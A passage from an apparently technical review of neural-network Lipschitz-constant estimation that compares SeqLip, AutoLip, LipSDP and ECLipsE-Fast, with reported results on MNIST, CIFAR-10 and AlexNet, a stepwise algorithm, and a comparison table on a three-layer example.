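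LiPopt bounds the maximum over free masks, so masks that no input produces can raise that maximum by at most 5% above the true constant in this network. Almost all of the product bound's roughly eightfold overestimate comes from bounding the layers separately. The experiment didn't include SeqLip, so it isn't known how much of this error SeqLip would have removed.

### Results on larger networks

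In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) ran SeqLip on larger image classifiers. For a seven-layer MNIST network with 99% accuracy, SeqLip gave about 72,000 and LipSDP about 67,000. Avant and Morgansen don't say which LipSDP variant they used, so 67,000 may not be a certified bound. For an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, SeqLip gave about 7,000. LipSDP ran out of memory on this network and the larger ones.

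SeqLip's estimate for AlexNet was 174 million, 32 times the 2018 value. Giving each of the three pooling layers its correct factor of 2 would explain a factor of 8 of this difference and leave a factor of 4 unexplained. Avant and Morgansen stopped SeqLip on the deeper VGG-16 after 48 hours without a result. SeqLip took about 0.02 seconds on Jordan and Dimakis's small networks, so it is fast only when the layers are narrow enough.

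Avant and Morgansen's own method improves the product bound for a chosen image and a maximum size of change. It calculates which ReLU units can't turn on within that range and removes them from the layer's matrix. It also lowers the slope of units that are off at the original image and can turn on only slightly. It then multiplies the norms of the reduced matrices.

For one MNIST image, this increased the certified radius from 0.00051 to 0.052, a factor of about 100. For one CIFAR-10 image, the radius rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042, a factor of 11. Both improvements are larger than any that SeqLip achieved over AutoLip in the 2018 experiments. The local bounds took 0.1 seconds to compute for the MNIST network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16. They apply only near the chosen image, so each image needs its own calculation.

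LipSDP can handle very deep networks by dividing them into blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues did this for networks with 100 units per hidden layer. LipSDP-Neuron took 20 seconds with five hidden layers and about 12 minutes with 500. The product is still a certified bound, but dividing the network loses information about how the blocks align, much as SeqLip does when it separates pairs of layers.

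### Certified bounds without a large optimization

A more recent method, ECLipsE-Fast, gives a certified bound lower than the product bound without a mask search or a semidefinite program. The product bound passes a single number from layer to layer. ECLipsE-Fast passes a matrix P_k, which records how strongly the earlier layers can stretch each direction. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* describes the calculation for activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1:

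1. Start with P_1 = I, the identity matrix.
2. For each hidden layer k, compute G_k = M_k · P_k⁻¹ · M_kᵀ and its spectral norm s_k.
3. Set P_(k+1) = (2/s_k)·I − G_k/s_k².
4. After the last hidden layer, return the square root of ‖M_K · P_K⁻¹ · M_Kᵀ‖.

If G_k has eigenvalue g in some direction, with g between 0 and s_k, the inverse of P_(k+1) multiplies that direction by s_k²/(2s_k − g). This factor is s_k for the strongest direction (g = s_k) and falls to s_k/2 for a direction that receives no signal (g = 0). The product bound uses s_k for every direction, so ECLipsE-Fast never gives a larger result.

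By the same formula, each activation layer can at most halve the squared bound, which lowers the bound by a factor of at most √2 (about 1.41). SeqLip's reduction per activation layer stayed below this limit in all the 2018 experiments on trained networks, but exceeded it on Jordan and Dimakis's synthetic networks.

In the two-unit network with M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and M_2 = (1, −1), ECLipsE-Fast reaches its limit and returns √2. The product bound is 2 and exact SeqLip gives 1. The same 2025 paper introduces a more flexible version, which replaces step 3 with

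P_(k+1) = (2c/s_k)·I − (c²/s_k²)·G_k

for any c between 0 and 2. With c = 1.9, the bound for the two-unit network falls to 1.03. A large c helps when the layers are badly aligned and hurts when they are well aligned. Every permitted choice gives an upper bound, so one can try several and keep the smallest.

The methods' estimates also differ on the earlier three-layer example, with M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = diag(4, 1) and M_3 = (1, −1). The LipSDP-Neuron value in the table comes from solving its optimization problem for this network.

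| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 3 |
| Formal global Lipschitz constant | 4 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 4.15 |
| Exact SeqLip | 5 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.88 |
| Product bound | 8 |

LipSDP-Neuron comes closest to the formal constant because it accounts for both hidden layers together. Exact SeqLip is tighter than ECLipsE-Fast in this example, but it requires an exhaustive mask search. ECLipsE-Fast needs only one spectral norm per layer, although each power-iteration step also requires solving a linear system.

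The original ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, and its memory use doesn't grow with depth. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound. On the small digit classifier of Kuang and colleagues, ECLipsE's bound was lower than the product bound by a factor of 1.5.

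Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extended ECLipsE to limited input regions in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Their method narrows the range of possible slopes for each unit and passes these ranges forward through the network. The computation grows linearly with depth. For very small regions, the bound approaches the Jacobian's norm at the centre, and no upper bound for the region can be lower than that norm. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite programming.

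### Whether researchers still use SeqLip

Several groups ran SeqLip as a baseline between 2019 and 2022. More recent papers on Lipschitz estimation mostly cite Scaman and Virmaux for the NP-hardness theorem and compare their methods with LipSDP, ECLipsE or the product bound. Xu and Sivaranjani, for example, cite the 2018 paper for that theorem and for approximations based on automatic differentiation that "do not provide strict upper bounds". This is true of Greedy SeqLip but not of AutoLip. Luo and colleagues still include SeqLip in their 2026 review, alongside LipSDP.

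AutoLip's bound for feedforward networks is still widely used under other names. Kuang and colleagues call it the "trivial bound", and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* describes it as "arguably the most popular" Lipschitz bound for large networks, because it is easy to use.
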